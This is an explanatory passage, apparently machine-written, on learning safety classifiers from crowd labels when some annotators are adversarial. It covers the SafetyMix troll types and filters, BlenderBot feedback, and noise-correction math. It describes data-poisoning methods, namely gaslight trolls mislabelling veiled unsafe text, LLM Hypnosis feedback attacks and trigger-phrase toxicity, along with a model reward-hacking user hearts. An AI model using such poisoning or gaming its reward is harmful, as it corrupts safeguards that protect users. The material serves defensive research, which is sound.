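# Learning a safety classifier from crowd feedback when some annotators are adversarial

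## What is being learned, and what can go wrong with the labels?

A safety classifier is a model that takes a piece of text and outputs the probability that the text is unsafe. Chatbot developers and online platforms use these classifiers to block abusive messages and to screen a model's replies before users see them. Training one requires many texts that people, called annotators, have labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Some annotators are paid crowd workers on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are members of the public who give feedback while they use a chatbot.

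Some annotators don't try to label correctly. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, checked its crowd labels by hand and found several prolific workers who had submitted labels without reading the text. Some answered at random, and others followed a fixed strategy to get through as many tasks as possible. All had passed the usual screening, including an approval rate of at least 98%. Feedback from chatbot users can also be misleading. The conversation logs used in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) include a user who praised the model after tricking it into harmful answers. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides the people giving feedback into helpers, who report in good faith, and trolls, who misreport deliberately or carelessly. It also introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark of safety labels from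 both groups.

The true label of a text is the one the operator wants to recover, but the learner sees only annotators' reports of it. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in their review of the field, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, that a well-defined truth does not always exist in subjective tasks. The standard methods nevertheless assume that every text has a single true label.

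### Three different goals

An operator may want three different things from the reports. The first and most familiar is the true label of each text in the collection, which the operator needs to decide whether to take down a particular message. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats finding these true labels as the primary goal of combining labels. The second is the label distribution, meaning the share of all texts that are unsafe, which lets the operator track whether abuse is rising without deciding individual cases. The third is a classifier that works on new, unlabelled texts. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) treats this classifier as the final goal and uses the crowd's labels only to train it.

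The operator can combine the reports on each text into one best guess and train the classifier on those guesses as if they were true, or train it directly on the raw reports and estimate the annotators' reliability during training. Ibrahim and colleagues find that training directly on the reports often performs better, possibly because it also uses the content of the texts.

### The transition matrix

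A transition matrix is a table of the probability of each reported label given each true label. Many papers call it a confusion matrix; *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) uses both names. For a troll who flips 80% of labels it looks like this:

| | Text is truly safe | Text is truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "safe" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
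| Reports "unsafe" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each column corresponds to one true label and sums to 1. Some papers put the true labels in the rows instead. The next table shows both columns for five kinds of annotator. Its last column gives the share of texts each kind would label unsafe if 10% of the texts were actually unsafe.

| Annotator | Truly safe text: reports (safe, unsafe) | Truly unsafe text: reports (safe, unsafe) | Reports "unsafe" |
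|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 10% |
| Troll who flips everything | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 90% |
| Troll who flips 80% | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | 74% |
| Answers at random | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| Marks everything safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% |

The troll who flips everything is as informative as the helper, because an operator who recognised this troll could reverse every report and have perfect labels. Reversing the 80% troll's reports gives labels that are right 80% of the time. The random annotator and the one who marks everything safe are useless, because their reports have the same distribution whether the text is safe or unsafe. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, call annotators who label at random "spammers" and give them a score near zero, while a good annotator scores near one. Accuracy would be a poor substitute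 for this score, because when 10% of texts are unsafe, the annotator who marks everything safe is right 90% of the time.

Four of the five annotators fit the one-coin model, in which a person has the same probability of being right on safe and unsafe texts. The annotator who marks everything safe doesn't fit it, because they are always right on safe texts and always wrong on unsafe ones. In all five matrices, a person's error rates are the same for every text with a given true label. Many methods make this simplifying assumption, although real annotators presumably make more mistakes on veiled threats than on open ones.

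### Describing a mixed crowd

A group transition matrix is shared by all annotators of one type. Ju and colleagues describe a crowd by giving each group a matrix *P* and a share *G* of the users, with the shares summing to 1. If all users contribute equally many labels on the same sort of text, a label from a randomly chosen user follows the weighted average *G*₁*P*₁ + *G*₂*P*₂ + … For example, if half the crowd are helpers who always label correctly and half are trolls who flip 80% of their labels, a random member reports a truly safe text as "safe" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The same is true for unsafe texts, so the averaged matrix has 0.6 in the two correct cells and 0.4 in the two wrong ones.

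Very different crowds can have the same average error rate of 40%. In one, 60% of annotators are accurate and 40% are trolls who flip every label. In another, everyone means well but mislabels 40% of texts. Telling these crowds apart requires several labels from each annotator. Over ten texts, a troll gets all ten wrong, while a well-meaning annotator in the second crowd gets about four wrong. The percentages of accurate annotators and trolls count people, but a classifier trains on labels, and a few prolific bad annotators can supply far more than their share of those.

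This crowd also shows that meeting one of the three goals doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Suppose again that 10% of texts are unsafe, as in the pool of utterances behind SafetyMix. The crowd reports 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of texts as unsafe. An operator who knows the averaged matrix can work back from 42% to the true 10%, and so recover the label distribution. But with one report per text, only one in seven of the texts reported unsafe really is (0.06 out of 0.42), so the best guess for every text is "safe", whatever the report, and this finds no unsafe texts. A classifier can still learn something, because it pools similar texts. If hundreds of messages contain the same kind of threat, about 60% of the reports on them will be "unsafe", against 40% for harmless messages, which is a detectable difference.

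How much harm bad annotators do depends on what the operator needs from the labels. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated human judges scoring AI systems, with up to 40% of the judges adversarial. Scores from a majority vote became much less accurate, but the ranking of the systems stayed more than 98.8% correct.

### Who labels what

Reports follow one of two patterns. In the redundant pattern, several people label the same text. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, most crowdsourcing services use this approach to deal with unreliable workers. Ju and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, and used the majority judgment. Each annotator normally labels only part of the collection, because it would be too expensive to have everyone label everything.

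In the self-labelled pattern, each user supplies both the text and its label, and nobody else labels that text. Each simulated user in SafetyMix supplies about ten texts this way.

Redundant labels let the operator check annotators against each other. When two people disagree about a text, one of them is wrong, and over many texts the pattern of disagreements shows who tends to differ from the rest. This inference assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's report gives no information about another's. Shared training may lead honest workers to violate this assumption, and trolls violate it deliberately when they coordinate. When users label their own texts, each text has only one label, so the operator can only compare it with the prediction of a model trained on other people's texts and look at how the same user labelled everything else.

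Self-labelling also lets a troll choose which texts to submit. Ju and colleagues use the term "gaslight troll" for one who submits only unsafe texts, worded to be hard to recognise, and labels them all safe. The training data may then contain no correctly labelled texts of that kind.

### Identifiable and consistent

Nearly all claims about these methods involve two terms from statistics, identifiability and consistency. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so that more data could in principle reveal it. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Identifiability depends on the problem rather than the method, so no method can consistently estimate a quantity that is not identifiable, but a bad method can still be inconsistent when the quantity is identifiable.

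The operator who sees 42% "unsafe" has one anonymous report per text. If the operator ignores what the texts say, that figure could mean that 10% of the texts are unsafe and the crowd errs 40% of the time, that 42% are unsafe and everyone is honest, or that 58% are unsafe and everyone flips their label. All three explanations predict the same distribution of reports, so collecting more reports would not help the operator tell them apart.

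If a second person independently labels each text and annotators err 40% of the time, the two labels will disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of texts. If everyone is honest, the labels will never disagree, so the operator can tell these two cases apart. But the labels will also never disagree if everyone reports the opposite of the true label. This is called the label-swap ambiguity. Swapping "safe" with "unsafe" everywhere, and honest annotators with dishonest ones, gives an explanation that fits the reports equally well. Adding annotators does not remove the ambiguity. The operator needs outside information, such as a few trusted labels (labels that the operator produced or checked) or the assumption that a particular annotator is right more than half the time.

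Training a classifier directly on the reports does not avoid the problem. Such methods fit the product of each annotator's matrix and the classifier's output, and many wrong pairs can have the same product as the right pair. With two labels, for example, a classifier that labels every safe text unsafe and every unsafe text safe fits the reports as well as the correct one if it is combined with matrices in which every honest annotator flips the labels. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) notes more generally that a method without guaranteed identifiability may learn a classifier that does not work.

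Consistency concerns what happens as data grow, so it matters whether the number of texts or the number of labels per text is growing. If three people from the mixed crowd above label each text, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Adding a million texts with three labels each would not change that, but adding more people per text would raise it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the error rate falls exponentially with the number of annotators, both for majority voting and for the best possible rule when the matrices are known. This requires a good enough crowd, so *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) separates competent annotators, whose accuracy is above one half by some margin, from adversarial ones, whose accuracy is below one half by some margin.

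More texts help in estimating the annotators' confusion matrices, since each text adds an observation of the people who labelled it. They can also improve the classifier, even with only one report per text.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, labeling shop products rather than safety data. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the true labels. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators raised this to 85.4%. Keeping the adversaries but collecting seven labels per item raised it to 91.0%.

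### Errors that average out, and errors that do not

Random mistakes do less harm to a classifier than their number suggests. Suppose every label flips with the same probability η, whatever the text. A classifier with true error rate *R* then disagrees with the reports at the rate

η + (1 − 2η) × *R*.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, takes this formula from 1988 work by Angluin and Laird. At a noise rate of η = 0.4, a classifier that errs on 5% of texts disagrees with 41% of the reports, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 44%. The better classifier still has fewer disagreements, so given enough texts, choosing the one with the fewest yields a good classifier. The number of examples sufficient for a guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which at 40% noise means 25 times as many as with clean labels.

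Once η, the fraction of labels that are flipped, exceeds one half, the factor (1 − 2η) turns negative and the ranking of classifiers reverses. The classifier that agrees most with the reported labels is then the worst one. If helpers always label correctly and trolls flip 80% of their labels, this happens when trolls supply more than 62.5% of the labels, and the threshold drops to 50% if trolls flip every label.

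Unequal error rates cause trouble sooner than equal ones. The usual condition is that the error rates on safe and unsafe texts sum to less than 1, so one of them can exceed one half. Suppose half the annotators are helpers who label every text correctly and the other half mark everything safe. The error rates are then 0 on safe texts and 0.5 on unsafe texts, which meets the condition. But a text that is certainly unsafe is reported as unsafe only half the time, so a classifier that calls everything safe disagrees with the reports as rarely as any classifier can. A correction based on the known matrix of error rates can still recover the information in the reports, but plain training on them will not.

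None of this depends on the annotator's motive. A liar who flips labels at random does the same damage as a careless worker with the same confusion matrix, and a lazy worker who always clicks "safe" does systematic damage without intending to. But a deliberate liar, unlike a careless worker, can choose which labels to falsify.

The damage then depends on how much choice the adversary has. Suppose the adversary labels a randomly chosen fraction η of the texts, with η below one half, and may flip any of those labels or none. Diochnos presents a proof, due to Sloan, that the number of examples that suffices for random flips also suffices here. If the adversary flips every label it can, the result is random noise. Each label it instead leaves correct removes one disagreement from the true rule and at most one from any inaccurate rule, so the true rule still has fewer disagreements. Assigning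 texts to annotators at random puts trolls in roughly this position. Even if they agree to lie about only one topic, honest annotators still supply most of the labels on it. The proof assumes that one of the candidate classifiers matches the true labels exactly and that training finds the candidate with the fewest disagreements, and neither is certain for a neural network.

An adversary who can choose which texts to mislabel across the whole data set needs far fewer false labels. Suppose one kind of threat makes up 10% of the texts. Flipping just over half of the labels on those texts, or a little over 5% of all labels, can make a flexible classifier treat this kind of threat as safe and so get 10% of texts wrong. Diochnos gives a similar mathematical example in which controlling slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces an error rate of at least ε. Enough data can overcome random flips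 of 40% of labels, but not these targeted flips if the adversary keeps control of the same fraction.

Users who write their own texts have even more freedom. Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary can replace both text and label, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once the adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error rate of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%. The adversary in the proof keeps submitting one rare text with the wrong label until both labels appear equally often. The data then look the same whichever label is true, so the learner cannot tell which is correct. This is a worst case, in which the rare text accounts for all of the permitted error, and ordinary traffic may be easier to learn from.

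## How much damage do bad-faith users do, and how much does filtering repair?

The worst-case proofs assume an adversary who plans every text and label. SafetyMix, published by Ju and colleagues in 2022, measures the damage from simpler trolls, each of whom follows a fixed rule and ignores the others. The classifier, with 128 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, but the researchers knew which labels were false, so they could compare every filter with a perfect one.

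### Six kinds of troll

The texts come from an earlier collection of 30,000 messages by crowd workers. Half are ordinary messages. For the other half, the collectors asked for messages that would be hard for a classifier, such as unsafe text without profanity. Each SafetyMix experiment draws only 200 texts for training and 24 for validation, because the task would be too easy with larger sets. With about ten texts per user, each experiment has roughly twenty users. Half are helpers who label everything correctly, and the other half are trolls of a single type.

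| Type of troll | Texts they submit | How they label them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Flip 80% of labels |
| Master | Hard, safe and unsafe | Flip 80% of labels |
| Lazy | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Replace 80% of labels with random ones |
| Safe | Ordinary and hard, safe and unsafe | Mark everything safe |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard, safe and unsafe | Mark everything unsafe |
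| Gaslight | Hard, unsafe only | Mark everything safe |

The test set has 1,000 correctly labelled ordinary messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The measure is balanced error, the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages. A classifier that labels every message safe therefore has a balanced error of 50%.

With helpers alone, the classifier's error is 4%. Replacing half of them with ordinary trolls raises it to 31%, and replacing half with master trolls raises it to 29%. Lazy trolls raise it only to 16%, because a random label is right half the time, so only about 40% of their labels are wrong. If the whole crowd is trolls who flip half their labels, the error is about 50%, no better than chance.

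The 31% figure is partly due to the small dataset. The mix of helpers and ordinary trolls produces random 40% noise, which enough data can overcome, but 200 texts are far too few. SafetyMix doesn't test whether more data would repair the damage without a filter.

### How the filters work

Most of the filters start with cross-validation. Ju and colleagues' released code splits the training texts into three parts, trains a model on two and uses it to predict the labels of the third, then repeats this until every text has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. A label that disagrees with this prediction is suspicious.

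The simplest filters act on single examples. One removes each text whose label disagrees with a model's prediction, and another keeps the text but flips its label. A model trained on the cleaned texts then cleans the validation set in the same way, and the final classifier trains on the cleaned data.

Soft bootstrapping, a method from 2014, works differently. It removes nothing and needs no cross-validation. During training it replaces each user's label with a blend of that label and the model's current prediction:

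target = β × (user's label) + (1 − β) × (model's prediction).

Suppose a user marks a text safe, the model gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, and β is 0.8. The model then trains towards an 18% probability of "unsafe" instead of 0%. If the model is confident and right, a false label pulls it less in the wrong direction.

User-based filters pool the evidence from all of a person's labels. Suppose the cross-validated model is right 70% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the unfiltered classifier in a crowd with ordinary trolls. Removing every label that disagrees with the model would catch 70% of the wrong labels but also discard 30% of the right ones. Counting disagreements per user works better. Over ten texts, a helper disagrees with the model about three times on average and an ordinary troll about six times. If the model's errors are independent, removing everyone with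 five or more disagreements catches about 87% of the trolls and loses only 15% of the helpers.

Ju and colleagues tested three filters of this kind. Whole-user removal discards everything from a user whose share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. The combined filter does the same and then also removes single suspicious labels from the users who remain. The third, which they call soft per-user robust removal, scores each text *x* as

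score(*x*) = α × *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) × *g*(the same user's other texts).

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the cross-validated model assigns to the label the user gave, and *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other texts. The filter removes texts whose score falls below a threshold. With α = 0.5, a text with *f* = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other texts average 0.9, but only 0.45 if they average 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the text in the first case and remove it in the second.

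### What the filters repaired

The table gives the balanced error in percent. The oracle is a filter that knows which labels are false and removes exactly those.

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 31 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Flip single labels | 6 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| Remove single examples | 5 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
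| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Remove whole users | 6 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| Combined filter | 5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Soft per-user score | 4 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Oracle | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

These are averages over ten runs, or five for the two soft methods, without standard errors, so differences of a point or two mean little. The combined filter's advantage is much larger. Against ordinary trolls, it cuts the error from 31% to 12%, which is 83% of the oracle's improvement. Against the other types, apart from gaslight trolls, it achieves between 71% and 80% of the oracle's improvement. In a crowd of helpers, it raises the error by about one point.

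The paper's main finding, that user-based methods work best, holds for the combined filter and, against some trolls, for the soft score. But removing whole users doesn't beat removing single examples in any column. Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users gives an error of 23%, compared with 19% for removing single examples. So the benefit comes from using a person's record together with the evidence on each text.

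Ju and colleagues also report each filter's precision (the share of removed labels that were false) and recall (the share of false labels that it removed). In the ordinary-troll mix, 40% of the labels were false before filtering, so we can use these figures to estimate how much data each filter left and what share of it was still false.

| Filter, with ordinary trolls | Precision | Recall | Labels kept | False labels among those kept | Error |
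|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Remove single examples | 57% | 68% | 52% | 24% | 19% |
| Remove whole users | 67% | 69% | 59% | 21% | 23% |
| Combined filter | 54% | 83% | 39% | 18% | 12% |
| Soft per-user score | 52% | 95% | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The combined filter discards about 60% of the data, including nearly half of the correct labels. The soft score leaves a much cleaner but smaller set, and the classifier trained on it is slightly worse.

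According to the paper, whole-user removal does poorly because it is too severe, since even a troll labels some texts correctly. The precision figures don't fit this explanation well. Whole-user removal kept more data than example removal, and slightly cleaner data, yet produced a worse classifier. One reason may be that with only about twenty users, each wrong decision keeps or discards about ten labels at once, so a few bad runs could make the average worse.

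Against ordinary trolls, flipping suspicious labels does worse than removing them (23% versus 19%). The example filter's precision is only 57%, so 43% of the labels it flips were already correct. By the same arithmetic, flipping lowers the share of false labels only from 40% to about 33%, while removal lowers it to 24%.

Ju and colleagues use transition matrices to generate the trolls' false labels, but the filters try to remove those labels without estimating a matrix or the share of trolls in the crowd. All of these methods, including the oracle, therefore lose the information that reversing a troll's reports would recover. With two possible labels, knowing that one is false means knowing the right one, so an oracle that corrected labels instead of deleting them would have 200 clean examples and presumably an error near 4%. The 8% error is therefore a limit only for methods that discard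 data.

### Why gaslight trolls defeat the filters

Against gaslight trolls, training without a filter gives an error of 21%. Soft bootstrapping leaves the error at 21%, and every other filter raises it, to 28% for the combined filter, 30% for the soft score and 38% for whole-user removal. The oracle's error is 5%, which shows that the remaining labels would have been good enough to learn from.

Every hard unsafe text in the collection is labelled "safe", so in cross-validation a model trained on two thirds of the data learns that such texts are safe, and its predictions for the last third match the trolls' labels. The example filter removed only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct. Many of these correct labels were probably helpers' "unsafe" labels, since a model that leans towards "safe" would tend to predict "safe" for those texts. Helpers' "unsafe" labels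 were the only correct examples of unsafe text in the collection.

Whole-user removal has the highest error in the table, which is harder to explain because it removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' labels with a reported precision of 100%. The validation set may be the cause. It has only 24 texts and also contains trolls' labels, and Ju and colleagues use it to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training.

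The true damage may also exceed these figures. Gaslight trolls attack the classifier's judgement of veiled messages, but the test set contains only ordinary ones. SafetyMix therefore doesn't measure the error on veiled messages, which an operator worried about veiled threats would want to know.

### Messages from BlenderBot 3

Real users don't each follow one of six rules. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the report on the chatbot's launch, lists learning algorithms that are robust to adversarial behaviour as a requirement for improving the system from its conversations. Ju and colleagues tested their approach on 81 of these conversations, using the 527 messages that crowd workers had judged and treating those judgments as correct. In the wider data set, crowd workers rated 31% of the human messages as poor. They rated 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, as rude or inappropriate.

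The test differs from SafetyMix in several ways. The users hadn't labelled their own messages, so Ju and colleagues treated each message as if its author had marked it safe. The crowd workers judged whether a message was a good response, so off-topic and nonsensical messages counted as trolling along with abusive ones. An existing safety classifier, trained on other people's labelled data, scored each message, and the soft method averaged these scores over the user's other messages.

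At various settings of α, the soft per-user score found bad messages with better precision and recall than the score of each message alone, which supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders. The trolls had no influence on the classifier used to score their messages, so the method's success despite the gaslight-like labels is less surprising. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new classifier on the filtered messages, so the test measures how well the method detects trolls but not how much of the damage it would repair. They also didn't test the combined filter, which did best on SafetyMix.

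Ju and colleagues describe this experiment inconsistently. They write that α = 0 turns the soft score into the per-example method, but in their formula, α = 0 leaves only the average over the user's other texts, and α = 1 gives the per-example method. Readers therefore can't be sure which of the plotted curves rely more on the user's record.

### Filtering real thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes

A year later, much of the same team applied one of the filters to real feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, an update trained on conversations with BlenderBot 3. About 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations, which the team identified by the share of messages that a safety classifier flagged.

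Users who are abusive to a chatbot do not necessarily give false feedback about it. In standard conversations, crowd workers rated 91.7% of the replies users had liked as good, compared with 84.8% of the replies without feedback. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. Adversarial users' likes were less reliable but still informative, and Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback may be genuine. Reports of inappropriate replies were unreliable in both groups, with crowd workers rating 44% of the reported replies as good in standard conversations and 50% in adversarial ones.

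The team trained a model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to predict whether a reply is good. They filtered the data by removing whole users, which was the weakest of the user-based filters on SafetyMix.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad reply | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowd workers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
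| Crowd workers' labels and filtered votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowd workers' labels, users' votes and existing safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering the users' votes improved the model by 1.3 points at judging the quality of replies and by only 0.3 at judging safety. Training on 22,928 labels from crowd workers worked far better than training on four times as many votes from users. The quality comparison somewhat favours the crowd workers, because other crowd workers labelled that test. But the gap is even wider on the safety test, which came from a separate data set. Adding the filtered votes to the crowd workers' labels made the model slightly better at judging quality and worse at judging safety. Existing data that people had labelled for safety raised safety accuracy to 98%.

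Xu and colleagues also updated the safety classifier that screened BlenderBot's replies, using crowd workers' annotations of real conversations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 51 to 98 for unsafe messages in data from the deployment. The old classifier had been running during that deployment, so the unsafe replies in the data were the ones it had missed, and its score was lower than it would have been on ordinary traffic. On one older set of hard examples, the new classifier scored 79, compared with 86 for the old one.

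### From filtering users to separate safety labels

Meta's later production systems relied less on cleaning up users' votes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart emoji. The model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely react warmly to being refused. The team tried to remove such data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They then kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety model, trained on experts' labels, to counteract them.

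A troll filter wouldn't correct for users who dislike refusals, because they are reporting their preferences honestly. If most of them share a preference that conflicts with the operator's definition of "safe", their votes agree and no individual stands out. The conflict also appeared when hearts were given more weight in training. The rate of heart reactions rose by up to 28% in a live test, while scores for safety and helpfulness fell. One model learned to get hearts by closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

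Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report a similar experience with Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. User signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, so trained annotators supplied the main training signal. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and they often skip it after a useful clarifying question. The ratio of positive to negative votes also varies with the type of conversation, so a model can predict votes from the type alone. These biases have little to do with trolls. Nie and colleagues ended up using the predicted votes only to help rank candidate replies for training. Their goal was engagement, so the study doesn't measure how well a safety classifier would learn from these signals.

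In one experiment, they had three annotators compare each pair of replies and trained models on the results. On a test set with one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, training raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same model improved from 66.8% to 71.0%. An operator who tests a filter on unchecked single labels could therefore miss a real improvement.

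Filters that look for disagreement may also remove the most useful feedback, because a label that corrects the model's mistake disagrees with the model, just as a troll's label does. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found a related problem in language models that judge revised answers. In its experiments, models revised replies from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, and a small model 53% and 26%. A stronger model then compared the two revisions in the cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose that revision in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. These figures are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with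 human annotators. In a cleaner test with deliberately planted errors, a model was 15.5 points less accurate at judging corrections that it couldn't have made without help.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. The rest included sincere requests, such as making a recipe vegan, that would be misleading as general training data.

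### Deliberate attackers

Honest bias may be the larger problem in ordinary traffic, but one determined user can still do damage. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user with only prompts and votes can change how a model trained on that feedback behaves for everyone. In their simulations, a few hundred malicious interactions mixed with ordinary feedback were enough to make a model repeat false claims or write insecure code. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of abilities might not reveal the attack. The study tested language models trained on votes and did not try to corrupt a safety classifier, but its result undermines the assumption that a large crowd of honest users dilutes any single attacker.

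A filter trained on outside data avoids the circularity that gaslight trolls exploit. *Optimus* (2025) tests one on a small chatbot that learns from its recent conversations. Automated attackers pose as normal users and try to make the chatbot give toxic replies, either to everything or only after a certain phrase. The defence brought the rate of toxic replies close to zero in both cases, even when the attackers tried to get past toxicity filters. It judges the conversations themselves, so it doesn't need a user's record.

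*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages instead of votes. If a user replies "I said YES or NO only", the method checks which words of the original answer become less likely when the model is shown that complaint, and trains the model to produce those words less often. Training on 14,000 real conversations improved an 8-billion-parameter model on every benchmark tested. The algorithm has no step that separates helpful complaints from malicious ones, so an operator would have to add a defence.

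Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, go further than the SafetyMix filters by estimating how reliable each user is. Their setting is a chatbot that shows two replies and asks which is better. The operator secretly draws the replies from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

½ + η × (μ − ½).

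With μ = 0.9, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 90% of the time, and one who clicks at random (η = 0) picks it half the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's η from these choices and keep the most attentive users. In a simulation with 400 users and 50 choices each, keeping the top 80% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. When the two replies came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, η could not be estimated from the choices, and the win rate stayed at 59%.

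Cai and Li's model covers careless users but not trolls. In the example above, a user who always picks the worse reply would choose the stronger model only 10% of the time. That would require η = −1, but Cai and Li restrict η to values between 0 and 1. The best fit in that range is η = 0, so the method would discard this user's informative answers as random clicking.

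## If the error rates were known, how would one correct for them?

An operator who knows how often each group misreports can correct for the errors on average, instead of filtering out the trolls' reports. We assume for now that the operator knows these rates, and we use the earlier mixed-crowd example throughout, in which 10% of texts are unsafe, half the users are helpers who label everything correctly, and half are trolls who flip 80% of their labels.

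### Recovering the share of unsafe texts

Let π be the true share of unsafe texts and *q* the share that users report as unsafe. Let *a* be the probability that a safe text gets the report "unsafe", and *b* the probability that an unsafe text gets the report "safe". Reports of "unsafe" are either false alarms or correct detections, so

*q* = *a*(1 − π) + (1 − *b*)π = *a* + *d*π, where *d* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

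This is one row of a matrix equation in which the reported distribution equals the transition matrix times the true distribution. For the whole crowd, the averaged matrix has 0.6 in the cells for correct reports and 0.4 in the cells for wrong ones, which gives 42% "unsafe" reports and 58% "safe" ones, as before.

The number *d* is the determinant of the matrix, here 0.2. If it isn't zero, the matrix has an inverse, which in this case has 3 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Multiplying the reported distribution by the inverse gives back the true one:

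- truly safe: 3 × 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.90
- truly unsafe: −2 × 0.58 + 3 × 0.42 = 0.10

With two labels, this is the same as solving the first equation for π, which gives π = (*q* − *a*)/*d*. Epidemiologists have used this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

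Rogan and Gladen considered a procedure a test only if it detects disease better than chance. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also works for procedures that do worse. The trolls are such a procedure, with *a* = 0.8 and *d* = −0.6. They report 74% of texts as unsafe, and the formula gives (0.74 − 0.8)/(−0.6), which is again 10%.

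### What one report implies about one text

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a text is unsafe given its label. Of the texts that trolls label, 8% are unsafe texts reported as safe (0.1 × 0.8) and 18% are safe texts reported as safe (0.9 × 0.2). If a troll labels a text safe, there is therefore a 31% chance that it is unsafe (0.08 out of 0.26). If a troll labels it unsafe, the chance is only 3% (0.02 out of 0.74).

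Reversing every troll label would thus give the correct label 80% of the time, but only 31% of the texts this marks unsafe would really be unsafe, because safe texts are so common. The probability that a text is unsafe also depends on its content. If a classifier gives a message a 50% chance of being unsafe before the troll labels it, a troll's "safe" label raises that to 80%.

Many training methods use such probabilities as weights or as substitutes for the missing true labels. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo, Yi and Wang (2024) warn that the probabilities are wrong if either the assumed error rates or the starting probability is wrong. Their method trains against the worst case within a fixed distance of the estimated probabilities, and gives substitute labels only to texts where the evidence is strong.

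### Correcting the training loss

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that is large when its prediction disagrees with the label. The two standard corrections change this loss so that training on false reports produces the same classifier as training on true labels.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, reweight the loss using the inverse matrix. Write *L*(safe) and *L*(unsafe) for the ordinary loss under each label. The corrected losses are

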